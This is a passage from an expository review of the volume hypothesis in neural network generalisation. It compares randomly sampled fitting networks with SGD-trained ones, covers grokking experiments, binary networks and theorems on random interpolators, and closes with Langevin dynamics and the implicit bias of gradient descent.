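In the polymer model, Yang and colleagues sampled only the weights of the small network that turns a pretrained language model's output into a prediction. They kept the language model's weights fixed, so the result does not cover them.

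A further experiment used networks with two hidden layers of varying width, trained on 250 examples to predict a number from a point's position. The typical network's advantage over networks trained with Adam shrank as the layers widened from 30 units to 1,000, and disappeared at the largest width, where the network had more than a million weights. The comparison was with Adam because SGD did much worse on this task. Additional experiments on the house, digit and polymer data showed a similar trend with width.

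These results support the volume hypothesis, since networks that generalise well fill most of the low-loss space. They also count against the claim that SGD samples in proportion to volume, because trained networks scored worse than typical low-loss networks when they should have scored the same. The small-sample guessing experiments also found a difference, but there SGD generalised better than the typical networks.

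Width may explain part of this reversal. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network improved SGD's results but made little difference to guessed networks. Yang and colleagues found that trained networks caught up with typical ones as width increased. The digit network in the table has only 1.4 weights per training image, so it may be hard to train well.

The typical network also depends on which networks one counts. Yang and colleagues compare networks at equal training loss, whereas guess and check keeps every network that labels the training data correctly. Volumes are also finite only if the weights are limited in size, and Zhang kept each weight within 2/√W of zero in layers of W units. With limited weights, a very low loss requires confident correct outputs on all the training examples, which many networks that fit the data don't have. Chiang and colleagues had already found that guessed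 networks with a lower normalised loss generalise better, so a typical network at very low loss may generalise better than a typical network that only fits the training data. Like the loss bins in that earlier work, a comparison at equal loss also leaves out any benefit SGD gets from reaching low losses.

### Networks that memorise before they generalise

The same group found a much larger gap in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but its test accuracy stays low until it abruptly generalises after much more training. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer that had to calculate the remainder of x + y, x² + y or x³ + xy² + y after division by 67. Half of the 67² = 4,489 input pairs served as training data.

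With AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step, the network grokked the first two rules and never learned the third. For the first two, typical networks at low training loss generalised well, but AdamW first found networks that had memorised the training data and only later found ones that generalised. The memorising networks occupied far less volume than the generalising networks at the same loss.

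The density also rose continuously from the memorising networks to the generalising ones, with no region of especially low volume between them. Zhang, Shang and colleagues conclude that grokking doesn't require crossing a barrier, contrary to an earlier theory that treated it as an abrupt phase transition. They compare grokking to a liquid that cools too fast to crystallise, becomes glass and then slowly rearranges. Their measurements rule out a barrier along the two quantities they tracked, but each point on their map combines an enormous number of networks, so there could still be bottlenecks in weight space. The group attributes the slow transition to gradients becoming very small once the training loss is low.

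When they held the overall size of the weights fixed, grokking nearly disappeared and AdamW stayed close to the typical networks throughout, though its accuracy was still slightly lower. They tried three widths and saw no clear effect, unlike in the group's earlier work. They also built an optimiser that applies the Wang-Landau idea using only the training loss. It generalised on x + y after about 2,000 steps, roughly as many as AdamW needed, with hardly any delay between fitting and generalising. The optimiser is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near the end, but it shows that a method designed to seek large volumes can find good solutions to this task.

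The third rule is a useful control. Typical networks failed to generalise on it, although some reached about 20 percent test accuracy, compared with 1.5 percent for random answers. Large volume doesn't guarantee good generalisation when the network has no strong bias towards the rule.

The group estimates that these maps take about 100 hours of GPU time per million steps, and the map for x + y took 60 million steps. A one-layer transformer on a small arithmetic problem is therefore close to the practical limit of the method on ordinary research hardware.

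### Binary networks with up to 600 training images

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the studies with opposite results had used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein's main experiments had at most 32 training images, and most of Yang and colleagues' data sets were larger. If the volume hypothesis becomes more accurate as data increase, both results could be right. To test this, Pakman and colleagues estimated g(A,Q) for ten-class problems with 30, 300 and 600 training images, from either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and 10,000 test images.

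All the weights were binary. The base network had one convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 units, with 75,958 weights in total. A deeper network had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had 128 hidden units and about twice as many weights. Several walks ran in parallel, each confined to its own range of test accuracy. The ranges overlapped, and the walks occasionally swapped networks. The slowest case took almost a billion steps per walk and 645 hours.

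For comparison, the group trained the same networks with BinaryConnect. This method keeps a continuous copy of each weight, uses only the copy's sign to calculate the output and the gradient, and applies the update to the copy. The group used Adam to set the size of the updates. The runs labelled SGD used small batches, and the runs labelled gradient descent used the whole training set at every step.

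The table gives results for the base network on MNIST. "Random sampling" is the test accuracy at which the density of perfectly fitting networks peaks. The last two columns give the error rate of random sampling divided by that of each training method.

| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Gradient descent | Error relative to SGD | Error relative to gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
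| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Randomly sampled networks that fit the training data generalise much better when there is more of it, even though no optimiser is involved. With 600 training images, a typical fitting network classifies three quarters of the test images correctly, compared with 10 percent by chance. This is strong evidence for a bias in the architecture, on a harder problem than anyone can solve by guessing weights.

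### Does the gap close with more data?

On this network, the gap between random sampling and gradient descent fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 training images to 16.6 with 300 and 13.5 with 600. The gap between random sampling and SGD fell from 27.4 to 11.7 and then 6.7. Three networks, two data sets and two training methods give twelve such comparisons. All twelve gaps narrowed between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, eight narrowed and four widened. Three of those four widened by 1.1 points or less, well within the reported variation between training runs. The fourth, the gap to gradient descent for the deeper network on MNIST, grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points.

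The gap in percentage points between any two methods shrinks as both approach perfect accuracy. If one method's error falls from 40 to 4 percent and another's from 20 to 2, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 2, although the first still makes twice as many mistakes. The ratio of random sampling's error to gradient descent's changed differently on the two data sets. On MNIST it rose for all three networks between 30 and 600 images, while on Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network. The claim that the advantage of gradient training generally diminishes with more data is therefore right for percentage points but not for relative error.

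Random sampling compares better with SGD than with gradient descent, but partly because SGD had the lower average accuracy of the two in 16 of the 18 cases. SGD's results also varied a lot. For the base network with 300 MNIST images, the reported spread was 8.0 points for SGD and 0.8 for gradient descent. Random batches evidently don't explain gradient training's advantage here.

Neither measure shows how unusual the trained networks are. Pakman and colleagues found that the density of fitting networks falls so fast on either side of its peak that a randomly chosen one would very probably have an accuracy close to the peak. For the base network with 600 MNIST images, the peak is at 75.0 percent, while gradient descent reached 88.5 percent with a spread of 0.5. The average accuracies differ by 13.5 points, but the two groups' accuracies probably hardly overlap.

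The peak also became sharper with more data in every network and data set, so trained networks could become less typical even as the gap closes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the accuracies of fitting networks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that a trained network scores 12 points above the mean. That is six standard deviations, and about one fitting network in a billion does as well. If more data cut the gap to 6 points and the standard deviation to 0.5, the trained network would be twelve standard deviations above the mean, and only about one fitting network in 10^33 would do as well. Finding out whether real trained networks become more or less typical would require measuring the density at the accuracy they reach.

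Data size also can't fully explain the earlier conflict. On handwritten digits in ten classes, Yang and colleagues found that typical networks beat SGD with 250 training images. With 300 such images, Pakman and colleagues found that SGD beat typical networks by between 6.5 and 14.9 points. On the spirals, typical networks did better with only 40 training points, close to the maximum of 32 images in Peleg and Hein's main range. The two digit experiments differ far more in network size than in data size, since the binary base network has about 250 weights per training image. They also differ in the kind of weights, the training method and whether the comparison holds the loss fixed. Mingard and colleagues found a near match at 10,000 images, which is consistent with a gap that closes as data increase, but they used a different kind of network and only two classes.

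The effects of network size also differ between studies. At perfect training accuracy, Zhang found that typical networks got worse with width and better with depth. Peleg and Hein found that width had no clear effect and depth was harmful. In the binary networks, width helped consistently and depth had mixed effects. Pakman and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular networks and data sets, and don't consider them central to the volume hypothesis. The differences still make it risky to extrapolate from any one of these experiments to a larger network.

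### Binary weights, accuracy windows and test sets

Binary weights make the density a simple count and avoid some problems of the earlier experiments. They can't be rescaled, so the experiment doesn't require a choice of norm for the loss or range for the weights. They also have the same size in every network, so a preference for small weights can't explain gradient descent's advantage. But each of these networks has only finitely many settings, and training has to use a continuous copy of the weights. The gap therefore reflects BinaryConnect as well as gradient descent in general, and it might be larger or smaller in an ordinary network.

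To save time, Pakman and colleagues limited the walks to networks with at most five training errors and to a window of test accuracy about ten points wide. They chose each window to include the peak, which they had located in preliminary runs. For the base network with 300 MNIST images, the window ran from 62.0 to 71.9 percent. SGD averaged 78.3 percent and gradient descent 83.2 percent, both above the window. The experiment therefore locates the peak but does not measure the volume of networks as good as the trained ones.

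The walks could also miss fitting networks that can be reached from the others only through networks with six or more training errors, or with test accuracies outside the window. Four independent runs on the deeper network with 30 MNIST images show roughly how much the estimates vary, but they could all miss the same networks because all the walks have the same limits. Inside the windows, the density has a single narrow peak, with no sign of a mixture of very good and very bad networks. A separate group of nearly perfect networks would lie outside most of the windows, although the preliminary runs would probably have found it if it had filled most of the fitting volume.

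A last difficulty is that Q depends on the test labels as well as the training set. Pakman and colleagues point out that generalising well is "not an intrinsic attribute of a training set alone". Reversing every test label in a two-class problem does not change which networks fit the training data or the volume of each function, but every network that scored 90 percent now scores 10. The peak of the density moves to the other end of the scale, with no change in the architecture or in what training does. A finding that good networks fill most of the fitting volume therefore applies to a network and a task together, and it can fail for the same network on another task, as it did for the transformer on the third arithmetic rule.

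## What has been proved about randomly chosen fitting networks

Networks that generalise well can make up most of the fitting volume on one task and little of it on another, so a theorem about this volume has to assume something about the task. The usual assumption is that a small network can compute the target, the function that produced the labels. Under this assumption, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that a random large network that fits enough training data will probably generalise. They showed that a target with a large prior volume takes few examples to learn, and that any function a small network can compute has a fairly large prior volume in a larger network.

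### From prior volume to sample size

Let p be the prior volume of the target. A guess that computes the target fits every training set, so guess and check stops at or before the first such guess. The chance that T guesses all miss the target is (1 − p)^T, which is at most e^(−pT). If T = ln(1/δ)/p, this upper bound equals δ, so the search ends within T guesses with probability at least 1 − δ.

Nothing changes if someone draws these T networks before seeing the training data. Guess and check then amounts to choosing from a fixed list of T functions. Suppose a function on the list mislabels a share ε or more of all inputs. It gets n random training examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn). The chance that any function this bad fits the data is therefore at most T e^(−εn). Leaving out a small term in ln ln(1/δ), this falls to δ when

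$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} .$$

This is the textbook result for a learner that chooses among about 1/p hypotheses. In the exact version by Buzaglo and colleagues, (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε examples are enough for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, about 250 examples are enough if the target's prior volume is one in a million, and about 390 if it is one in a trillion.

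As the amount of data grows beyond this, the share of the fitting volume taken up by networks with error above ε shrinks exponentially. The volume hypothesis is therefore provably true whenever the target has enough prior volume for the amount of data.

### Copies of a small network inside a large one

The coding-theorem bound is only an upper bound on volume, so it can't guarantee that p is large. Buzaglo and colleagues instead found a lower bound by counting copies of a small network, the teacher, inside a large one, the student. They assumed that both networks have the same depth, that each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, one of which is zero, and that the activation function maps zero to zero, as ReLU and tanh do.

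A student network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, one output and no constant terms can copy a teacher with only 5 hidden units. The two networks match if five of the student's hidden units have the teacher's 500 incoming and 5 outgoing weights, and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero. The 99,500 incoming weights of those 995 units then have no effect on the output and can take any values. Copying the teacher therefore fixes only 1,500 of the student's 101,000 weights.

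If Q = 4, the student contains at least 4^99,500 copies of the teacher, and p is at least 4^−1,500. Then ln(1/p) is at most 2,079, so about 21,000 examples are enough for an error below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. A bound that counts every setting of the student's weights as a separate hypothesis would require about 1.4 million examples.

The saving is smaller in deep networks, because the weights from spare units to copied units in the next layer must also be zero. Two layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them, and copying a teacher with 10 units per layer fixes 1,000 of these. If every unit has its own scaling factor, as in networks with batch normalisation, setting that factor to zero switches a spare unit off. Copying the teacher then fixes only about 300 parameters per layer. In both cases, the required number of examples still grows with the student's width.

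The argument depends on redundancy in the weights. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with a computer that reads bit strings of a fixed length and ignores everything after an end marker. A random string is again more likely to encode a short program, because the bits after the marker can be anything. If the computer accepted only strings that stop at the marker, only one string would encode each program, and short programs would lose their advantage.

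It is unclear whether real tasks have small enough teachers. The group calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to match the test error of two standard image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To match ResNet-18's error of about 30 percent, the teacher could have only one eighth of the channels in each layer and about 241,000 weights. To match ResNet-50's error of about 25 percent, it could have only one twentieth of the channels and about 159,000 weights. These teachers would have to label every photograph correctly, and no known network does that even on MNIST. The proof also holds for a teacher that makes some mistakes, but the required number of examples then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

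### Continuous weights

If weights can take any real value, a random weight has zero probability of being exactly zero, so exact copies have zero volume. Buzaglo and colleagues avoided this problem only for two-layer networks, by assuming that no training example lies too close to the teacher's decision boundaries. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the argument to ReLU networks of any depth by counting approximate copies.

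They draw each weight uniformly between −M and M and keep networks whose outputs are within a tolerance τ of every training label. They assume that the labels contain no errors, that the training inputs are independent and bounded, and that a ReLU network of width w and depth d, with weights in the same range, matches the target to within τ/2 on every possible input. The large network has width W greater than w and depth D of at least d. A random network that fits n examples then misses the target by more than τ on a share of new inputs of order

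$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n} ,$$

with high probability, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the number of inputs and outputs.

In the proof, each copied weight can vary within a narrow interval around the small network's value. Each spare unit gets tiny incoming weights from the copied units and a constant term close to −M, so its sum stays negative and the ReLU outputs zero. The weights leading out of the spare units are unconstrained. If the large network is deeper, the extra layers pass the copied signals on almost unchanged.

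Let V be the share of weight space that these approximate copies occupy. They all fit the data, so the fitting networks occupy at least V. A network with error above ε fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−εn), so the networks that fit despite having error above ε occupy, on average, at most e^(−εn) of the weight space. Dividing this by V, we find that a random fitting network has error above ε with probability at most e^(−εn)/V. This leads to the same formula as before, with V in place of p, and doesn't need a list of guesses.

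About wWD weights are restricted to intervals. The intervals have to be narrow because a small change in the weights can grow by a factor of up to Mw in each layer of the small network. The logarithm of the required precision therefore grows in proportion to d, which gives the factor d. Some deep networks are much less sensitive to changes in their weights, so their factor can be far smaller.

Suppose w = 10, d = 3, W = 100 and D = 10. Then wdWD is 30,000. The usual bound for the full class of large networks depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks this is roughly the number of weights times the depth, which here is about 91,000 × 10, or roughly a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 10 percent requires 300,000 examples by the new bound and about 10 million by the usual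 one.

The constants and logarithms are large. With ten inputs, one output, all inputs and weights between −1 and 1, and τ = 0.1, the most detailed form of the bound in *Deep lifts* is about 113,000/n, so it gives no information unless there are more than about 113,000 training examples.

### Training sets of 16 and 600 images

The experiments on random fitting networks used far too little data for the theorem to limit their error. Even without constants and logarithms, the bound of 30,000/n is 50 for 600 examples and 1,875 for 16, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why random networks that fit 16 handwritten digits label almost 83 percent of new ones correctly. It doesn't conflict with that result either, because it only gives an upper limit on the error.

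The simpler formula can explain the experiments only if the target's prior volume, p, is larger than seems plausible. With 600 images, Pakman and colleagues found that typical fitting networks had an error of about 25 percent. For the bound to be that low, ln(1/p) must be below 600 × 0.25 = 150, so p must be above about 10^−65. In a network with binary weights, a copy of the teacher could then fix at most 216 of the 75,958 weights, and it is hard to believe that so few could classify every digit correctly. With 16 images and an error of 17.2 percent, more than 6 percent of all random networks would have to compute the target exactly.

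The bound is probably loose because it counts only networks that compute the target, although many others fit the data and make few mistakes. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that a standard bound on the average error uses P(S), the volume of all fitting networks, which is at least as large as p. This second bound helps only if random networks fit the data much more often than coin flips would. If P(S) is 2^−n, as it would be for coin flips with two classes, ln(1/P(S))/n is 0.69 however many examples there are.

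### Wrong labels

Madhow and Wang also let an adversary see the training inputs and change up to m labels by a bounded amount. The random network must fit the changed labels, but its error is still measured against the true target. The error is of order W(wD + m)d/n, up to logarithms. This result needs about 4m/D extra units per layer, a weight range that grows with n, and inputs that don't bunch together along their first coordinate. The proof adds narrow spikes to the small network, one for each changed label, and counts approximate copies of the extended network, though random fitting networks need not contain such spikes.

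In the example above, W × d is 300, so the bound exceeds 1 as soon as one label in 300 is wrong. Real networks can tolerate much more noise. When Mingard and colleagues randomised a fifth of their MNIST labels, the error of the Gaussian process rose only to 5.8 percent.

### Exact recovery

With perfect labels and enough training examples, a randomly chosen fitting network can have zero generalization error. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) proved this in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* for networks with real-valued outputs and analytic activation functions. A function is analytic if a power series describes it near every point, which is true of tanh but not ReLU. They also assume that the inputs come from a continuous distribution and that some setting of the weights computes the target exactly.

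Each example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy. Additional examples keep reducing the dimension of the set of weights that fit the data, until almost every remaining setting of the weights computes the target. This takes at most p − d + 1 examples, where p is the number of weights and d is the dimension of the set of weights that compute the target. For the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x and the target 6x, the weights with θ₁θ₂ = 6 form a curve, which has dimension 1, so the limit is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 examples. Adding redundant weights increases both p and d, so a larger model doesn't necessarily need more data.

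### Wide and deep matrix factorisations

A model with even simpler mathematics shows what can go wrong when there is less data. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement is a known weighted sum of the entries. The matrix has low rank, which means that all its rows are combinations of a few rows. The learner's answer has the form

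$$W = W_d\,\sigma(W_{d-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1)\cdots) ,$$

where the number of weight matrices d is the depth, their inner dimension k is the width and σ is the activation function. In the linear case, W is simply the product of the matrices. Alexander and colleagues calculate the test error only on measurements orthogonal to the training ones, so a learner needs a useful bias to do better than chance.

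A theorem shows that as the width goes to infinity with the depth fixed, random networks that fit the data generalise no better than random networks drawn without regard to the data. The theorem requires an activation function with σ(−a) = −σ(a), such as tanh or a linear activation, which rules out ReLU. The weights must be independent, symmetric around zero and scaled down as the width grows. A network counts as fitting if its training loss is below a fixed threshold, so at a given width, a much stricter threshold might still lead to good generalisation.

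The reason is that the entries of W become independent Gaussians in the Gaussian process limit. Each column of W is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Two such inputs are orthogonal, so the covariance between their outputs is zero in the first layer, and an activation function of this kind keeps it at zero in every later layer. Fitting some measurements therefore gives no information about the others. Two images of a handwritten seven, however, share many pixels, so a very wide network tends to give them similar outputs, and Gaussian processes generalise well on images. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that wide image classifiers need gradient descent.

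Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved that, in the linear case with two weight matrices, gradient descent closely recovers the matrix with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Their theorem requires small steps, very small starting weights and measurements that roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Combined with the theorem that random sampling fails, this result gives what Alexander and colleagues believe is the first proof that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent.

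Depth has the opposite effect. In the linear case, the product of many random Gaussian matrices is close to rank one, because one direction grows much faster than the rest. If the target also has rank one and the measurements preserve the size of low-rank matrices, a nearly rank-one matrix that fits the measurements must be close to the target. Alexander and colleagues proved that, at fixed width, the probability that a fitting network is far from the target falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth. They assumed Gaussian weights, rescaled so that the product has norm 1, like the target. The constants depend on the width, so the guarantee is meaningful only when the network is deep enough relative to its width.

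They checked both results on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements. Guess and check got worse with width until it did no better than chance, and improved with depth until it did nearly as well as gradient descent. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh activations, and somewhat less well with leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover. These results don't contradict the exact-recovery theorem, which can require up to 26 measurements for a 5 × 5 matrix.

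The experiments on images showed a different pattern, in which extra width had no effect or helped, and extra depth had mixed or harmful effects. The matrix theorems suggest why the results for depth differ. In those theorems, depth helps because it strengthens a bias towards rank-one matrices, and the target has rank one. The same bias would presumably hurt if the target had full rank. A deep ReLU classifier is biased towards giving nearly all inputs the same label, which is little help in telling two digits apart.

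As networks get wider, the guarantees from counting copies weaken in proportion to W. Randomly chosen fitting networks do get worse with width in matrix factorisation, but they mostly don't on images, so the guarantees are too pessimistic for images.

### From random sampling to SGD

The guarantees from counting copies all concern networks drawn at random from those that fit, and none shows that SGD samples in proportion to volume. Yoshida and colleagues call it increasingly evident that SGD behaves like uniform sampling, citing experiments by Valle Pérez, Mingard, Chiang and their colleagues, but their proof doesn't involve SGD. Buzaglo and colleagues argue more cautiously that, with enough data, fitting networks that generalise badly take up very little volume, so a training method that generalises badly must be strongly biased towards that small region.

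Suppose SGD never finds any function more than K times as often as random sampling from the posterior does. Then it finds bad functions at most K times as often, and about ln(K)/ε extra examples make up for the difference. For K = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 69 examples. In the earlier network with two weights, K is 1.5. On MNIST, the ratio was mostly below ten for the functions that Mingard and colleagues could compare, but it could be far larger for the others. Nobody has proved an upper limit on K for SGD on real networks.

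Madhow and Wang prove a limit for one kind of non-uniform sampling, which chooses among fitting classifiers with probability proportional to e^(−βL), where L is the average cross-entropy loss. A network that labels all its training examples correctly among s classes has a loss between 0 and ln s, so K is at most s^β. They consider this a more realistic model of trained networks, though its connection to gradient descent is only heuristic. The guarantee also holds only when the preference for low loss is weak. At β = n, which corresponds to the usual Bayesian likelihood, the correction adds ln s to the bound on the error. For ten classes that is 2.3, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

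A large K isn't necessarily harmful, because SGD may be strongly biased towards good functions. In wide linear factorisations with two weight matrices, gradient descent generalises because it ends close to the target, where randomly chosen fitting networks seldom lie.

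## Why training might follow volume and where it departs from it

No theorem limits how far SGD can depart from sampling by volume, so the case for expecting a match rests on less formal arguments. Mingard and colleagues argue that when functions' volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the functions with larger volumes probably also have larger basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to them. Suppose one function has a million times the volume of another. Training would have to favour the smaller one by a factor of a million to find both equally often. In the two-weight unit, gradient descent never changed a function's probability by more than a factor of two.

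This argument predicts a match only where the differences in volume are very large, which is consistent with the poor match Mingard and colleagues found after randomising a fifth of the labels. The two-weight unit also differs from real networks in that half of its starting points already fit the data, which guarantees some agreement with the posterior. With 10,000 training images, practically no random start fits, so nearly all of a function's basin lies outside the region where the network computes that function, and the basin's size depends on the paths that training takes. Training presumably reaches a large region more easily, but nobody has proved this for real networks.

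One analogy for training is the evolution of RNA, a string of four kinds of bases that folds into a shape. Some shapes have vastly more strings than others, and mutation tends to produce these shapes before selection can compare them with rarer ones. Biologists call this the "arrival of the frequent". The frequencies of shapes among random strings predict those in natural RNA fairly well. Mingard and colleagues consider the arrival of the frequent a better model of their experiments than any theory of equilibrium, because they stop training at the first perfect fit. But gradient steps follow the slope of the loss, whereas mutations are random. In the two-weight unit, for example, mutation would change both weights, while gradient descent only ever changes one.

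Matthews and colleagues proved in 2017 that gradient descent on a linear regression, started from weights drawn from a Gaussian prior, ends at an exact sample from the posterior. Each step changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs, so the part of the weight vector at right angles to all those inputs never moves. Training brings the rest to the only value that fits the data. Conditioning the prior on an exact fit has the same effect on the distribution of the weights.

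The two-weight unit illustrates this when trained with squared loss to output exactly 1 at the training point. Every run then ends with w₁ = 1 and w₂ unchanged, so the test labels 11, 01 and 00 have probabilities 0.50, 0.34 and 0.16. These exactly match the posterior probabilities given an output of exactly 1, but not the guess-and-check posterior, which requires only a positive output and gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

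Very wide networks trained with tiny steps behave almost like linear models, but the proof for linear models does not carry over directly. In a linear model, the same kernel describes both the prior and training. In a deep network, the Gaussian process kernel describes the prior, while the neural tangent kernel describes training. This may be why, on handwritten digits, the neural tangent kernel gave a distribution over functions that differed from the posterior.

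### Gradient descent with uniform noise

Adding the right kind of noise to gradient descent turns it into a method for sampling the posterior. Let C(θ) be the cross-entropy loss summed over the training set, plus a penalty on large weights that represents a Gaussian prior. The Langevin equation is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla C(\theta) + \eta(t), \qquad \langle \eta_i(t)\,\eta_j(t')\rangle = 2T\,\delta_{ij}\,\delta(t-t') .$$

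The first term moves the weights downhill. The second is random noise, independent from moment to moment and equally strong in every direction, and the temperature T sets its strength. After a long enough time, the probability density of the weights settles to

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-C(\theta)/T} .$$

The slope carries probability downhill at a rate of p∇C, and the noise spreads it out at a rate of −T∇p. For this density, the two flows cancel everywhere. At T = 1, the density is the likelihood times the prior, which is the Bayesian posterior over weights.

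As Smith and Le (2017) point out in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the chance of finding the weights in a particular valley is then proportional to the integral of e^(−C) over that valley. Width has a large effect on this chance in high dimensions. If two valleys have the same shape and depth but one is twice as wide in each of 20 directions, the wider one is 2^20 (about a million) times as likely.

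This posterior is softer than P_B(f|S), because it gives networks that misfit the data less weight instead of excluding them. In the two-weight unit, with its single training example, about a third of the draws at T = 1 would get the training label wrong. The difference matters less when there are many examples and the network can fit them all confidently.

### How SGD differs from Langevin dynamics

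SGD has noise of its own, because each small batch gives a slightly wrong estimate of the slope. Smith and Le approximate it by an equation like Langevin's, in which the covariance of the noise is gF(θ). The matrix F(θ) describes how the gradients of individual examples vary, and the noise scale is

$$g \approx \frac{\epsilon N}{B}$$

for learning rate ε, N training examples and batches of size B. If F were constant and proportional to the identity matrix, SGD would follow the Langevin equation at a temperature proportional to g. Even then, it would sample the posterior only at settings that happened to give T = 1. Going from batches of 32 to batches of 512 cuts the noise scale by a factor of 16.

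The noise affects which solutions SGD finds. Smith and Le trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 handwritten digits and found that test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate, as the formula predicts.

But F isn't constant or uniform. In the two-weight unit, the only training input is (1,0), so no choice of batches can move w₂. More generally, each example contributes one gradient, so at any moment the noise from N examples spans at most N independent directions. The main network that Mingard and colleagues trained on digits had about 1.85 million weights and 10,000 training images, so the noise left more than 99 percent of the directions untouched at each point. The noise also fades as the fit improves. If the loss has zero slope on every example, as when a network fits its targets exactly under squared loss, the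 noise vanishes and SGD stops where it is.

Reaching equilibrium may also take too long. At temperature T, the typical time noise takes to carry the weights over a barrier grows as e^(ΔC/T), where ΔC is the barrier's height in summed loss. A barrier that adds only 0.01 to the average loss on 10,000 examples has ΔC = 100, which at T = 1 multiplies that time by about 10^43. Mingard and colleagues warn that arguments from equilibrium may hold only on "prohibitively long time-scales".

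Noise can't be the main reason why networks generalise, either. Gradient descent on the whole training set has no batch noise, and Mingard and colleagues note that it generalises about as well as SGD when it converges. It usually did better than SGD in the binary networks of Pakman and colleagues. If training without noise also roughly follows volume, the starting points and the shape of the loss must explain this more than random exploration does.

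### What happens after the first fit

Without a penalty on large weights, cross-entropy training of a network that can fit its data has no equilibrium distribution. The loss C keeps falling toward zero as the weights grow, so e^(−C/T) approaches 1 far from the origin, and its integral over all weights is infinite.

For linear classifiers, it is known where training goes instead. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied data that a linear classifier can label perfectly. They proved that although the weights w grow forever, their direction converges:

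$$\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert} \;\to\; \underset{\lVert u\rVert = 1}{\arg\max}\; \min_i \; y_i\, u\cdot x_i .$$

Here x_i is a training input and y_i is its label, either −1 or 1. The limit is the direction with the largest margin to the nearest training example.

The cause is how cross-entropy treats examples that the classifier already gets right. Suppose the weights have length 10 and two such examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. Their sums are 10 and 20 in size, and the loss is about e^10, or 22,000, times as steep for the nearer one. Later steps therefore depend almost entirely on the nearest examples and push the boundary away from them.

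According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the limit doesn't depend on the starting weights or the step size, provided the steps are small enough. Every run of a linear classifier therefore approaches the same boundary. After enough training, P_SGD concentrates on one function, while the posterior can remain spread over many. Runs can then differ only in how they classify inputs that lie exactly on the limiting boundary.

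The two-weight unit has such an input. The maximum-margin direction for its one training point is (1,0), and the test point (0,1) lies on the resulting decision boundary. Training keeps increasing w₁. Once w₁ exceeds |w₂|, w₁ + w₂ is positive and the test point (1,1) gets the label 1. The label of (0,1) still depends on the sign of w₂, which is random. The test labels 11 and 01 therefore each end up with probability 1/2, and the probability of 00 falls to 0.

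| When training stops | 11 | 01 | 00 | Average errors if the true labels are 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as w₁ is positive | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0.875 |
| As soon as w₁ is at least 0.545 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| When w₁ is very large | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Posterior, for comparison | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.75 |

The stopping rule alone changes which functions training finds, and it can make their probabilities match the posterior by accident. If every run stops once w₁ is at least 0.545, the probabilities equal the posterior's exactly, although that threshold has nothing to do with volume. So when longer training brings an optimiser closer to the posterior, as Mingard and colleagues saw with Adam and Adagrad, even longer training could take it past the posterior.

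Here, longer training helps if the true labels are 11. If they are 00, the average number of errors rises from 1.125 at the first fit to 1.5 in the limit.

The final approach to the limit is slow. In the two-weight unit, w₁ grows roughly as the logarithm of training time, so it takes about a thousand times as long to get from 0 to 10 as from 0 to 3. Soudry and colleagues use this slowness to explain why it can help to keep training a classifier long after it stops making training errors.

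A large margin can also explain generalisation without appealing to volume. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that standard bounds guarantee low test error for linear classifiers with large margins, even when infinitely many other classifiers fit the data. The theory is less complete for deep networks, though the convergence result extends to deep linear networks with exponential loss. Peleg and Hein estimated larger margins after SGD than after guessing, which suggests that something similar happens in ordinary classifiers.

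### Volume near degenerate solutions

Any theory of how training follows volume needs to describe the shape of the region around a good solution. In neural networks, many weight settings compute the same function, so the points of lowest loss usually form curves and surfaces that sometimes cross, rather than the single point at the bottom of a bowl shown in textbooks. Such models are called singular, and singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes the volume around their lowest points.

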